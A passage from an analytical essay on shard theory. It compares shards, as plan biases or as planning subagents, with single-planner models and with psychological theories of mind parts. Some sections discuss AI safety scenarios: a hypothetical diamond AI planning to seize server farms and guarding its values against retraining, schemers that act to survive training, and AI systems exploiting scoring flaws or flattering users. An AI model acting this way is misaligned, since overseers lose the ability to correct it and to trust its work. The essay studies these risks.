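People therefore compare plans largely in sequence. Someone thinks of going to the gym, then of going to a café, and keeps whichever thought has the higher valence. Byrnes thinks this is necessary because each thought involves a pattern of activity across much of the cortex. The café and the gym would need different patterns in the same neurons, so nobody can fully think both thoughts at once. He does allow for some competition between possibilities while a thought is forming. He also cites recordings by Johnson and Redish (2007), which indicate that rats at a fork in a maze imagine the two routes one after the other.

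If Byrnes is right about the neurons, a juice-shard and a sociable shard couldn't develop full plans at the same time and would have to take turns using the same machinery. A baby with plan A in mind would switch to C if C came up, since C's 2.1 is higher than A's 1.9, and would drop B immediately if B came up next. The order of the plans wouldn't matter if the baby waited long enough, but a hungry baby might grab the pouch before it thinks of anything else.

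The Thought Assessors resemble small scoring biases. Each responds to what the current thought predicts, and none of them searches. But Byrnes gives innate circuitry a continuing role that shard theory does not require. One Thought Assessor learns to predict valence, and the innate system often uses that prediction but can also override it. For example, when an animal short of salt expects to taste some, an experience that had always been unpleasant suddenly becomes attractive. In shard theory, reward builds the shards during learning, and nothing innate has to check a plan at the moment of decision. Byrnes's model therefore supports a single planner more than it supports shards in particular.

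It also shows how one desire could get more help from planning than another without having a planner of its own. Byrnes considers a hunger striker who wants both food and freedom. He traces both desires to innate drives, but notes that the striker will use foresight and advance commitments almost entirely to pursue freedom. His explanation is that making such commitments involves thinking about oneself, which people strongly associate with how they look to others. These thoughts therefore trigger social instincts such as pride, which favour the hunger strike. On this account, the two desires differ in which thoughts they are linked to, though an onlooker might mistake the wish for freedom for a clever subagent and hunger for a stupid one.

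### Stored answers and general-purpose search

Machine learning has a distinction similar to the one between habit and planning. In direct optimisation, a system searches for a good answer to each case as it arises, as a planner does. In amortised optimisation, training adjusts a network in advance until it can produce a reasonable answer in one pass, so the computation needed to find good answers is spread over all the network's later uses.

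Policy-gradient training produces amortised answers by default, which makes shards much easier to explain. They could be loosely connected parts of a network, each storing a response to some family of situations. A part would become more active the more the current situation resembled those in which its response had earned reward. The parts would compete because the network must combine their outputs into one probability distribution over actions.

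On that description alone, shards would be action biases. They become plan biases when stored evaluations guide a direct search. In game-playing systems such as MuZero, a trained network suggests promising moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are, while a search procedure explores the consequences. The network's suggestions act as a proposal bias and its estimates as a scoring bias. MuZero shows that this arrangement can work very well, but its programmers supplied the search procedure, whereas under shard theory, reward would have to build one.

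The arrangement also assumes that separate parts of the network do the biasing. A network could do most of its computation while interpreting the situation, so that by the time it represents possible actions, only one is left, with no others to compete with it. Or each reward could slightly adjust the whole network, producing a single circuit in which no part is more specific to juice than to company. The agent might then behave as the table predicts without containing a juice-shard.

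A more radical objection is that shards would not keep control of a good general-purpose planner. Consider a child who feels drawn to the kitchen after school without knowing why, because the planner registers the pull but has no access to the stored knowledge behind it. By noticing when the pull occurs and what usually follows, the child can work out that the attraction is something sweet. The child can then plan for sweet things even in a house with a different kitchen, where the old trigger is missing, and can treat this goal and others discovered the same way as clues to a more general goal. If that continues, the planner might end up with one unified goal and use the shards as convenient shortcuts. Training might favour such an agent, because an explicit goal lets it develop new habits where the old ones fail.

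One way to unify the baby's goals would be to average each shard's weights across the two contexts, giving each shard a weight of 1.5. Plans A and B would then score 1.5 each and plan C would score 2.1 wherever the baby was looking, so seeing the pouch would no longer change the scores.

Defenders of shard theory reply that the search machinery probably developed because heuristics that used it earned more reward. On this account, shards directed the search from the beginning, and there was no independent planner that could take over from them. The child who investigates the pull toward the kitchen also needs a motive, which on this theory comes from other shards. Training also won't necessarily produce an agent with a unified goal just because such an agent would earn a lot of reward. It would have to get there through a long series of small adjustments, each of which depends on what the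 agent did and what happened next.

The reply explains well where the planner gets its direction, but it is less convincing as a reason to expect the original shards to keep their influence. If investigating its own impulses regularly leads to reward, the child will develop stronger shards that favour doing so, and may well come to act on a few general goals most of the time. Those goals would still have come from shards, but a description of the child in terms of juice pouches and friendly faces would by then be very inaccurate.

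### Whose goal is it?

A shard can have more influence than the phrase "just a bias" suggests. Suppose the juice-shard only adds 2 × P(juice | plan) to the score of every plan. If someone puts the pouch in a cupboard while the baby watches, plans that involve opening the cupboard now score highest. The baby as a whole pursues juice as flexibly as its planner allows. Knowing that the shard itself does no searching would be little help to someone trying to keep the baby away from the juice.

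This objection is correct about what the agent does while the shard is active, and it shows that an agent made of biases need not be easy to stop. The shared-planner reading still predicts limits on what a shard can do. All shards share the same mistaken beliefs, and even a very strong juice-shard can't cause a trip to the kitchen if no process ever proposes one. When the juice-shard becomes inactive, the search for juice should stop unless another active shard or a stored plan keeps it going. On this reading, even when someone hides biscuits from their future self, a shard contributes only by making the planner rate that plan highly.

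Whether the goal belongs to the shard or to the shard and planner together depends partly on what we mean by a goal. If we mean the outcome that the agent's efforts are directed at, the shard seems to supply it, since without the juice-shard the planner still works but plans how to get company instead. Having a goal could also mean being able to reach that outcome by different routes as circumstances change, which takes both the shard and the planner. Without the planner, the juice-shard has no plans to score, though the baby may still have its grab reflex. Byrnes takes a similar view of the learned and innate systems in his model, which he compares to two connected gears in one machine. The innate system rates thoughts but does not understand the world, and the learned system can't pursue a thought that the innate system rates as bad.

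Looking for something that the whole network maximises does not help. Pope pointed out on AXRP that researchers can rewrite a neural network as an optimiser with an explicit objective, called an energy function, and get exactly the same outputs. The energy function is as hard to interpret as the network's weights, because it is not about outcomes in the world model.

Even the choice of outcome may not depend on the shard alone, as Pope's sentiment classifier shows. The classifier learned from only 200 examples. It works well enough on ordinary sentences, but searching every possible sentence or internal state for the highest score would probably turn up nonsense. A juice-shard might similarly give an excellent rating to a plan that ends with a picture of juice.

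How often this matters depends on how many plans the planner considers. Suppose the juice-shard mistakenly rates one in every thousand plans higher than any real juice plan. A planner that considers ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding one of these, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01. A planner that considers 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%, so the baby will nearly always follow a misrated plan instead of going after juice, as it nearly always would with the weaker planner.

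Pope thought that people do not aim to maximise these internal scores. Hardly anyone would want brain surgery that left them convinced that everything was going well. This reluctance fits a planner that stops at the first good plan, or one that also takes into account other shards' biases against being fooled. Either way, the agent's goal depends on how the planner uses the scores and how widely it searches. Improving the planner could therefore change what the agent pursues, even if every shard stayed the same.

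## Shards that use the world model to plan

On the stronger reading of shard theory, some shards do part of the searching themselves. A juice-seeking shard, for example, would use the world model to predict where an action leads, and revise the plan until the prediction includes juice. A shard that only biases scoring can't do this, because it can only rate the plans the planner produces.

A shard can plan using only machinery it shares with the rest of the network. Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) imagines how training could leave an AI with a lasting desire for diamonds. Late in the story, the network has learned something like a programming interface for planning. The world model predicts the consequences of a rough plan, and other parts of the network can change the plan. The diamond-shard changes plans in ways that raise the predicted number of diamonds.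 It can therefore arrive at a plan to take over server farms, even though the AI has never been rewarded for taking one over.

This shard has no beliefs of its own, so only a test for search could distinguish it from a plan bias. A plan bias only has to learn to rate outcomes, while a planning shard has to learn to turn a low rating into a useful change to the plan.

### How a reflex could become a search

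The baby's most advanced rule so far was to execute one particular motor command if the world model predicted that it would bring a juice pouch into view. To become a planning shard, this rule has to cover other movements, use predictions further into the future, and apply in more situations.

What the baby learns from one movement could plausibly spread to others, because the condition, that the world model predicts juice, is the same for every movement. If the network represents this condition in one place, a reward for turning left can also strengthen the link between predicted juice and movements the baby has never used to get it. The baby would then have a single rule that favors any movement predicted to lead to juice. If the network instead has separate parts for separate movements, each part will need its own rewards.

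Looking further ahead greatly reduces how much a baby has to learn. With ten possible movements at each of four steps, there are 10,000 sequences, and a baby that relied on habits would have to find the useful ones by chance. A baby that could apply its rule to predicted situations as well as the present one could search for any of them. This doesn't explain how training finds such a procedure, though. Turner's answer is that the diamond links the steps. He imagines an AI that solves a maze, finds a diamond at the end and receives a reward. If the AI already represented the diamond when it set out, that representation helped to produce the early steps, so the reward strengthens its influence on them too.

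The AI in the story begins with a reflex much like the baby's. Its designers start with a network that has already learned about the world from a large body of data and from imitating people. They reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects, so that only the concept of a diamond distinguishes what is rewarded from what is penalised. Later they offer it a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which yields more diamonds on average (2.5). Turner expects this to make the shard favour plans more strongly when they are predicted to yield more diamonds.

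The designers also put a diamond at the end of every task, from crossing a room to winning a game of simulated chess. The diamond-shard therefore gains strength in every task, while a maze-solving shard gains strength only in mazes, and it comes to be active in most situations. This result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. A child who gets juice in the kitchen and company in the playground doesn't find the same thing in both places.

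By this stage a shard's rules may contain searches. In one of Turner's examples, a nearby person's emotional state triggers a rule that searches four steps deep for ways to please people and abandons the search after fifteen time steps. The rule starts like a reflex but then does a short piece of planning. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish such a rule from the goal-setting habits that Cushman and Morris propose, in which the planner does all the searching.

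The last ingredient is a world model that includes the agent. Turner gives the example of someone who wants pretzels only when a bag is nearby. If that person imagines walking past the bag and out of the house without accounting for the effect of seeing the pretzels, the prediction will be wrong. An agent that learns by predicting what it will see next therefore predicts better if it learns when its own shards activate. Turner thinks a network would not learn this while training on a fixed dataset, because its computations don't affect what it sees later.

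Turner says that he made up many of the details and that some will be wrong. He gives the least detail about planning, the part that matters most here. He expects planning routines to appear shortly after the diamond-shard forms, unless the earlier training has already supplied them, but he doesn't explain how reward would build them. Critics have complained that shard theory starts with simple rules and ends with shards that negotiate, with very little explanation in between, and its defenders concede that the gap is substantial. If the earlier training did supply the planning routines, they existed before the diamond-shard and could serve any other shard equally well, which would make them a shared planner.

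### The argument from self-control

The account of how shards develop is incomplete, so much of the case for planning shards rests on how people behave. Someone trying to eat less sugar walks the long way round a supermarket to avoid the sweets aisle. Most people refuse heroin, even though they know how strongly it would act on the brain's reward system. Udell's law student turns down a top school to avoid becoming more egotistical.

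The argument from these cases has four premises:

1. People avoid some situations because of what they would do there, or what they would become.
2. The shard that the situation would activate or strengthen doesn't produce the avoidance, so other shards must.
3. To produce it, those shards must represent their rival and predict that it will become active or grow stronger.
4. A shard that predicts what a rival will do, and acts to prevent it, is planning.

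The conclusion is that some shards plan, and that they plan against each other.

The supermarket case requires less foresight than the others. The shopper only has to predict one purchase, and probably remembers several like it. The law student has to predict a change in their own character over three years, without having been through it. The heroin case is in between, since the feared change is large but might follow a few doses.

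People don't always avoid things for the reason given in the first premise. Many people refuse heroin because they expect an overdose or an arrest, or because the idea of injecting anything disgusts them, and none of these reasons involves a change in their values. The shopper may also take the long way round out of habit, and would then keep doing so even if the shop stopped selling sweets. The law school is a better example, because the student wants the money and objects only to the person they would become there.

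In *Shard Theory*, Udell uses the heroin example mainly to argue against the view that trained learners aim at reward itself. If they did, heroin should attract anyone who knew its effects. The fact that so few people take it is decent evidence against that view of human motivation, but it has no bearing on how many planners a person has. He also thinks the student's choice is mysterious if people have fixed goals and choose careers only as a means to them. The choice does suggest that the student's values can change and that the student knows this. But a single planner that judged the future by the student's present values would also have a reason to turn the place down.

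The second premise is plausible on any version of shard theory, since the sweets-shard is unlikely to push the shopper away from sweets. The third premise is weaker because it assumes that the shards opposing the sweets predict what will happen in the aisle. Some part of the shopper has to make that prediction, but it may not be those shards.

### Udell's internal game theory

Udell thinks large shards can make such predictions. He describes a small shard as just a circuit that responds to some input with a set sequence of behaviour, and sees no point in treating it as a planner. But he reasons that the largest shards can be quite intelligent, because shards together make up most or all of the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer. Shards are also confined to one brain, and can affect anything only through their connections with each other, the body's movements and the process by which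 the brain learns to predict its surroundings.

Shards that plan with the world model have some conflicting interests and some shared ones, and Udell suggests modelling the large ones as players in a negotiation game. A shard that merely reacts can't take part in the game, and Udell expects planning shards to outmaneuver it completely wherever their goals conflict.

Someone who alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding bars fits this picture well. A coalition of shards controls the drinking-shard by keeping the person away from anything associated with alcohol. When the person encounters such a thing, the drinking-shard activates and takes over. Udell sees this as a failure of negotiation. More skilful shards would look for a common policy that each could accept in the contexts where it is active. He compares this search to moral philosophy, in which people test a general rule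 against their intuitions about particular cases. The policy would be arbitrary in situations where no shard has a stake.

Udell also considers how shards might influence learning. People seem to get better with age at recognizing their past mistakes, sometimes long afterward, and he admits that shard theory doesn't explain this well. He suggests that shards may learn to keep certain thoughts in or out of mind so that the brain's predictive learning strengthens those shards and weakens their rivals. Someone who tries not to think a certain thought might be keeping it from getting credit for an accurate prediction. He calls this suggestion underexplained.

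The game theory describes the binge drinker well, but it would fit many other patterns too. Udell can attribute abstinence to a successful coalition, relapse to a failed one and steady moderate drinking to a good bargain. Unless he says in advance which shards are present, how strong they are and what each can predict, the theory redescribes the behaviour more than it explains it, and doesn't support the claim that shards negotiate.

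### A single planner in the supermarket

A planner that predicts its own later choices would avoid the sweets aisle too. Suppose the aisle is a short cut, and a shopper at the door is deciding whether to take it. The shopper's world model predicts a 60% chance of buying and eating sweets after entering the aisle, and no chance otherwise. Three plan biases affect the score. One adds 0.5 for the short cut. A health-shard subtracts 2 × P(eating sweets), and a sweets-shard, only faintly active at the door, adds 0.2 × P(eating sweets). The score for the short cut is

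0.5 − 2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.58

and the score for going round is 0, so the shopper goes round. In the aisle itself, with sweets on every side, the sweets-shard's weight rises to 3. Buying then scores 3 − 2 = 1, and the shopper buys. The same person avoids the aisle from the door and gives in once inside, which is what the argument from self-control set out to explain.

In this calculation, the health-shard responds only to the shared world model's prediction about eating sweets, so it doesn't need to represent the sweets-shard. If the model were less accurate about the shopper and put the chance of eating sweets at 10%, the short cut would score 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.32. The shopper would take it and then buy the sweets.

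The pretzel example explains how ordinary learning could lead a world model to make such predictions. Turner's diamond AI protects its values in much the same way. If it considers a plan that would make it care less about diamonds, it predicts that the plan will lead to fewer diamonds, so it rejects the plan. The rejection depends only on rating predicted outcomes, so the diamond-shard wouldn't have to search, though Turner allows it to.

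A person can be concerned about the distant future without having a shard that plans. *Broad picture of human values*, an essay that treats shards as learned reactions to the world model, gives the example of a lollipop-shard that supports a professional career because the salary would buy a lot of lollipops. The world model makes all the predictions about the future, and the shard reacts to them. The law student's shards could react in the same way to a prediction that the student would lose friends and become conceited.

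An agent may also resist some changes to its values without foreseeing them. *peligrietzer's shortform*, a series of forum notes, gives the example of someone who tries taking ketamine before studying maths and finds it very rewarding. The reward creates a new shard that favours doing it again. But the person has also learned what the drug does, and an older, stronger shard opposes those effects. Since one reward usually strengthens a shard only a little, the older shard outweighs the new one, without either having to think about the other. This protection is weaker when a single reward is very large, so an agent still needs foresight to avoid heroin.

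These explanations are simpler than Udell's because they need one process that makes predictions instead of several. They don't show that he is wrong, because a person with planning shards could behave just like the shopper above.

### Telling a planning shard from a foresighted planner

One useful experiment would be to make the shared world model wrongly predict that the shopper will walk past the sweets without buying any. A single planner would then take the short cut, but a health-shard with its own knowledge of the sweets-shard would still oppose that route, so some resistance should remain. This is the false-belief test again, except that the false belief is about the agent's own future behaviour instead of the location of the juice.

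That test would miss a planning shard that uses the shared world model, as Turner's diamond-shard does. The earlier test for search could detect one. In that test, an experimenter blocks the shared planner from proposing certain plans. Here, the experimenter might block plans that use a new phone setting to stop the phone's owner from buying sweets.

Sabotage would be more striking evidence. Suppose a friend offers the shopper enough money to make the aisle the best option even allowing for the sweets, and the shopper agrees to go in. If the shopper then leaves their wallet and phone in the car, and the scores of the available options don't account for it, some process may be working against the rest of the agent's plan. A single instance could be ordinary forgetting, so the experimenter would need to see it happen regularly, and only when the health-shard had been active.

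Shard theorists have described a similar case, in which some shards deceive others. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. Her shards for pleasing Rick query the world model and get back a plan in which she converts. Her other shards would oppose that plan, so the Rick-shards promote only going to church, with reasons the rest of her will accept: it is respectful, the service might be interesting, and she can always leave. She goes, enjoys Rick's approval, gradually acquires a religion-shard and converts.

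If this happened as described, the Rick-shards would be subagents by most standards. But if all Alice's shards share one world model, the shards that oppose conversion also have access to the prediction and should oppose churchgoing just as strongly. The deception works only if the prediction reaches some shards and not others. One reply is that much planning is unconscious, so a shard might query the world model without the rest of the brain getting the answer. The Rick-shards would then have at least some private information, which would make them much more than biases on a shared planner.

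Alice could also convert without any part of her having planned it. She has many passing thoughts about Rick and church. The thought of converting meets strong opposition and disappears, but the thought of sitting beside him on a Sunday meets none. The thoughts that survive lead her to go to church, and unplanned experiences then lead her to convert. Her behaviour and her own account of her reasons could be the same in this case as in deception. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know whether something in her brain already represented her conversion before she first went to church, and whether that representation helped select her excuses.

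### Whether planning shards take control

If some shards plan, they might gradually gain control of the whole agent. For example, a planning shard for health steers a person away from sweet shops, and one for work steers them away from video games. The shards for sweets and games are then rarely active, so they are rarely reinforced, while the planning shards are reinforced regularly. Several accounts of shard theory include this argument, usually as a prediction about advanced agents.

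Suppose a health-shard and a sweets-shard each add 1 to the score of the action they favour. Under the rule for combining scores, the two actions are then equally likely. If rewards raise the health-shard's contribution to 4 and leave the sweets-shard's at 1, the chance of choosing sweets falls to 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. If the health-shard's contribution reaches 6, the chance falls below 1%. The agent can therefore almost stop choosing sweets without the sweets-shard weakening, provided the health-shard keeps growing and both are active when the agent chooses.

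But the health-shard's strategy is to prevent that situation from arising. Suppose that when the binge drinker is in a bar, the drinking-shard contributes 5 and the shards against drinking contribute 4, so the chance of drinking is about 73%. The person then stays away from bars and doesn't drink for a year. If the other shards grow only through rewards at work and at home, and that growth doesn't carry over to bars, the chance of drinking on returning to a bar will still be about 73%.

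#### Do unused shards decay?

Reinforcement learning alone gives little reason to expect a shard to weaken when it is kept inactive. In the policy-gradient formula, each update depends on how the network's weights affected the probability of the action it took. An inactive shard didn't affect that probability, so the update leaves it roughly unchanged. Staying away from bars also prevents experiences that would weaken the drinking-shard directly, such as drinking and feeling terrible. A planning shard might therefore weaken a rival more by activating it where it would fail.

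Other features of training can cause decay. Programmers often shrink every weight by a tiny fraction at each step (weight decay). If the fraction is one in 100,000, a weight that nothing else maintains will fall to about 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps. New learning can also overwrite an unused shard's weights. However, a shard that shares most of its weights with active parts of the network may survive, because the rewards for those parts maintain the shared weights.

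A shard could also lose control of behaviour without disappearing and later regain it, as the overtrained rats' sensitivity to the value of their reward did.

#### Can a shard represent its rivals?

The takeover argument requires some part of the agent to know which situations activate or strengthen which shards. This knowledge could be crude, and it doesn't have to include the concept of a shard. Knowing "I always buy sweets when I go down that aisle" is enough to keep a rival shard inactive. To prevent a rival from growing, the agent also has to understand something about how it learns. Most people have only a rough understanding of how they learn, and much of it comes from watching others, as when a student notices how law school changed an older cousin.

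An AI might have better information than a person. Turner says his diamond AI could read its own weights, look at logs of its training, compare itself with earlier saved copies and try out an update on an isolated copy before accepting it. It could also arrange to restore an earlier version if its values began to shift. Only an already very capable system would have these abilities, so they might help a planning shard keep control, but they don't explain how it gained control.

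The representation may also belong to the shared world model instead of any one shard, in which case the sweets-shard can use it too. When active, that shard can favour plans that lead back to the aisle or oppose plans to join a gym. The shards that gain most from shared self-knowledge are those active when the agent makes its long-term decisions.

#### Which shards would win?

A shard that can plan well may still be inactive when an important decision is made. *Value drift threat models* (2023), which discusses how a capable AI might lose its values as it improves itself or builds successors, points out that people writing moral philosophy often leave out fun, although they care about it a great deal in everyday life. Similarly, an AI might design its successor while only some of its shards are active, and the successor might inherit only those. Turner describes a related danger in his diamond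 story, where a power-seeking shard could become unusually active after training ends and push for a quick change to the network before the other shards can respond.

*Value drift threat models* also suggests that the strength of shards may follow a power law, with a few very strong shards and many weak ones. How far this concentrates control depends on how steep the law is. With 1,000 shards, if the strength of the *k*th strongest is proportional to 1/*k*, the top ten have about 39% of the total strength. If it is proportional to 1/*k*², they have about 94%. The case for a power law rests mostly on analogies with human power and researchers' citation counts, so it is hard to say which figure, if either, is close to the truth.

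A commenter on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* questions Turner's assumption that training mostly elaborates shards that already succeed. At any point in the network, an update strengthens every input that would have contributed to the rewarded action, including inputs from minor shards. Very large networks might therefore preserve many alternatives. But the commenter adds that a few shards could still come to dominate if successful parts of a network take over weights from unsuccessful ones early on, leaving the unsuccessful parts less and less room to improve.

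Foresight doesn't guarantee control either. *Value drift threat models* describes a hypothetical AI that sees its values changing but can't stop it, like a superintelligent addict trying to quit heroin, and another that notices the change but takes it for moral progress. An agent's more sophisticated shards might also merge or compromise, leaving the agent controlled by something none of them would have produced alone.

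The takeover argument is therefore plausible for an agent that can predict its own learning and choose what it learns from, especially if its training weakens unused shards. It is much less convincing for a network whose programmers choose every training task. Such a network can affect which situations arise within a task, but it can't skip the tasks that strengthen its other shards.

### What training selects

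A planning shard could also become dominant without doing anything to its rivals, if training favours shards like it. The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, addresses this possibility. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains that the model is about cognitive patterns, the computations in an AI that drive its behaviour. Under the model, a pattern should be more likely to survive, and so to have influence once the AI is in use, if it leads to actions during training that cause training to keep it.

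The follow-up describes three kinds. Fitness-seekers aim for that continued influence itself or something closely tied to it, such as reward. Schemers want it because it will give them the power to pursue some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of narrower aims that happened to work during training, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the specific tests it will face.

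A schemer, which predicts how training will affect it and acts to survive, is the most like Udell's large shards. A kludge is closer to a set of shards that bias actions and plans without looking beyond the task. If there is one best way to behave in training, the best-adapted pattern of each kind will behave that way. Then even intense selection by behaviour can't favour the schemer over the kludge. An argument that training produces planning shards needs another reason, such as that they are easier to learn or keep working when the tasks change.

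A comment on *Physics of RL*, an essay that models how reward-seeking might emerge, offers two reasons of this kind. First, when an AI trains on many tasks, a pattern that applies to all of them can gain from rewards on each if what it learns on one carries over to the others. Suppose there are 20 tasks with 100 rewards each. A heuristic for one task gains from 100 rewards, while a general pattern gains from 2,000 if everything carries over, 290 if a tenth of the benefit does, and 100 if none does. The second reason is that some patterns improve faster. An AI that reasons explicitly about how to get reward may start out bad at it, but its reasoning could lead it to try effective strategies it would otherwise miss.

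Both reasons favour general planning, but the pattern in these examples plans for reward. Turner expects a different outcome because in his story the diamond-shard forms before the AI understands its own training, so a shard for reward arrives late and remains fairly weak. The diamond is also present in every task, so the diamond-shard has the same advantage of generality. If the tasks had less in common, reward might be the only thing linking them. A dominant planning shard could then have very little to do with juice, diamonds or anything else the agent learned to pursue early on.

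Researchers often see AI systems exploit flaws in the way their work is scored. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that this doesn't show the systems are reward-seekers, because the same exploit could also come from a desire to appear successful, a long-term scheme or a kludge. These causes would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. A capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward whenever they became available, while a kludge would probably not pursue a strategy far from anything in its training.

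The follow-up also notes that the model leaves out the effects of an AI reflecting on its own motives, which may turn out to be the main influence on them. A planning shard that did well in training might therefore lose influence later, when the agent starts to consider which motives to keep. The model also leaves out cultural change, which the follow-up expects to matter once AI systems can remember more, communicate better with each other and remain coherent for longer. People's motives depend heavily on culture as well as on the conditions in which their ancestors evolved.

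## How shards compare with subagents in theories of the human mind

Theories that divide the mind into parts are much older than shard theory, and they differ in how much each part can do on its own. In some theories a part is little more than a habit, while in others it has beliefs, makes bargains and may have a name.

### Minsky, Internal Family Systems and Ainslie

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described the mind as a society of simple agencies. Kaj Sotala (2019), in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, quotes an example from Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. Minsky is getting sleepy while working on a problem, and he imagines that a rival, Professor Challenger, is about to solve it. Challenger had never been interested in such problems, but the anger keeps Minsky working for a while. Minsky interprets this as his agency for Work exploiting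 Anger to stop Sleep.

Minsky's agent Work aims to solve the problem, but it can't directly switch Sleep off or Anger on. Minsky thinks evolution removed such direct connections because a species that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die out. Work can only arouse Anger by bringing up a memory or a fantasy, so it must have learned something about what sets Anger off, but it doesn't need a world model of its own.

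Minsky's example closely resembles the juice-shard that brings up a memory of drinking juice because doing so has led to juice before. If thoughts of rivals had kept Minsky at his desk on earlier evenings, reward could have reinforced them without any search by Work. If the trick was new, some part of his mind had to predict that it would succeed, and that part could have been Work or a planner shared by his whole mind.

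Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy that grew out of family therapy, credits the parts with much more. The wiki entry *Internal Family Systems* lists exiles, managers and firefighters, each of which might have its own goals and beliefs. Exiles hold painful memories. Managers try to keep life under control to prevent those memories from surfacing. Firefighters act to stop the pain once it has started, even if that damages the person's reputation, and might, for example, set off a drinking binge. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* explains that managers dread this loss of control, so managers and firefighters are usually opposed.

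*What Is Going On In IFS?* gives the example of a client whose therapist asks them to look inside for the part that is sabotaging a relationship. The client finds a snake called Sabby, who has been protecting them from heartbreak since their last breakup. The client is supposed to discover all this rather than make it up, and has to ask Sabby whether she accepts a bargain. Sabby therefore has a belief about what relationships lead to, a wish to prevent it and some ability to negotiate. The evidence for her is what the client experiences after a therapist asks for a part. A single mind with a good imagination could produce that too, much as novelists sometimes find that their characters refuse to do as they are told.

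The psychiatrist George Ainslie divides a person across time. In his theory, the interests that compete for control are mostly successive states of one person, and they conflict because of how people discount delayed rewards. A reward of size *A* after a delay *D* has the value

*V* = *A* / (1 + *kD*)

where *k* measures impatience. Suppose an evening's drinking is worth 60, a clear head the next day is worth 100, and *k* is 1 per day. Five days ahead, the drinking is worth 60/6 = 10 and the clear head 100/7 ≈ 14, so the person intends to stay sober. At the bar the figures are 60 and 100/2 = 50, and the person drinks. If value fell by a fixed percentage each day instead, the order would never reverse.

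Ainslie explains willpower as a bargain between these successive interests, in which each choice sets a precedent. If the drinker expects tonight's choice to settle the next three nights as well, four evenings of drinking are worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125 and four clear mornings are worth about 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, so the drinker narrowly prefers to stay sober. A birthday makes a good excuse because it doesn't count as a precedent, so the drinker compares only tonight's 60 with tomorrow morning's 50 and prefers to drink.

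While an interest is dominant, it can use everything the person knows and the person's full ability to plan. It can also constrain the interests that follow it, for instance by having the person leave their money at home. So it has its own goal but no private beliefs or planner. This account makes the bargaining Udell describes more definite, and its prediction about the binge drinker differs from shard theory's. On the simplest version of Ainslie's account, the drinker's preference reverses because the drink is near in time, while shard theory would predict that the sight of the bottle has an effect of its own. An experimenter could test this by showing the drinker a bottle that nobody may open until Friday and seeing whether the drinker's plans for Friday change.

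### Sotala's bids and protectors

*Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* presents Sotala's version of IFS, in which subagents are more like reinforcement learning agents than small people. Each tries to achieve or prevent something by sending thoughts and feelings into consciousness, and learns from whether that worked.

One subagent is a default planner, which looks for the best thing to do and tries to do it. Protectors develop after something has gone badly wrong, and they overrule the planner when it seems to be heading for the same trouble again. Sotala gives the example of Eric, who grows up in a home where disagreeing is unsafe. He develops a protector that makes him agree to whatever anyone asks. As an adult he takes on far too much, but saying no still feels dangerous, so he develops another protector that keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that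 isn't enough, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for breaking his promises.

No protector has to have planned Eric's behaviour, even though it looks like a strategy. Each protector could be a response that happened to bring relief and grew stronger as a result. The default planner might eventually have found something better, but Sotala thinks waiting for it could be dangerous, partly because the planner has no direct access to the protectors' goals.

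The subagents can't all control the muscles at once. Sotala follows a model by Redgrave (2007) and McHaffie (2005), in which the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, settle the conflict. Different brain systems send bids for or against an action to the basal ganglia, which send back signals that inhibit the losing systems. Sotala imagines someone eating at a restaurant in Jurassic Park. While the meal is going well, the hunger system's successful bids keep the threat system inhibited. When two velociraptors burst in, the threat system's bid rises sharply, and the basal ganglia start to inhibit eating and stop inhibiting running away.

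This inhibition could also stop a baby from dithering between juice and a friendly adult, without its shards needing foresight or negotiation. In the earlier example, going for the juice scored 1.9 and going to the adult 1.2 when the baby was looking at the juice, and 1.1 and 1.8 when it was looking at the adult. Suppose the plan under way lowers the other plan's score by 0.8. If the baby has set off for the juice and glances at the adult, the juice plan scores 1.1 and the adult plan 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0, so the baby keeps going. If it has set off for the adult and glances at the juice, the adult plan scores 1.2 and the juice plan 1.9 − 0.8 = 1.1, so it again keeps going.

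In Sotala's account, the strength of a subsystem's bid depends on how likely the subsystem thinks it is that the action is best, and on how much weight the brain gives its concern. Suppose Eric's planner is 80% sure that he should refuse a request, and its bids have a weight of 1. A protector puts only a 30% probability on refusal being a disaster, but its bids have a weight of 5. The bids are then 0.8 for refusing and 1.5 against, so Eric agrees. Sotala compares this to an implicit calculation of expected utility, and infers that Eric's failure to refuse may be reasonable for the system as a whole. That depends on whether the weight of 5 still suits Eric's circumstances. If it dates from a childhood home he has left, the calculation leads him to a bad decision.

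Some of Sotala's subagents are just habits. He describes someone who checks their phone whenever they are bored, because it has often shown them something interesting. To change the habit, they first practise noticing the urge, so that a more goal-directed subagent can bid for something else, such as smiling and attending to pleasant sensations. If that feels better, learning strengthens the new response until it wins without help. Imagining the benefits can also recruit subsystems that care about them, but only to the extent that the person believes the benefits will follow. Under stress, the old habit is more likely to win because it is quick and has worked before.

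Sotala admits that the neuroscience of such moments is only partly understood. There is some evidence for bidding in a much simpler animal, the lamprey. Separate regions of its brain appear to handle behaviours such as tracking prey, clinging to a rock and fleeing, and each sends a bid that depends on the fish's surroundings and internal state. The basal ganglia hold back every behaviour by default and release the one with the strongest bid. But an animal can choose this way without any of the bidders planning, so the evidence for bidding doesn't support the idea of clever subagents.

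### How much of the difference is verbal

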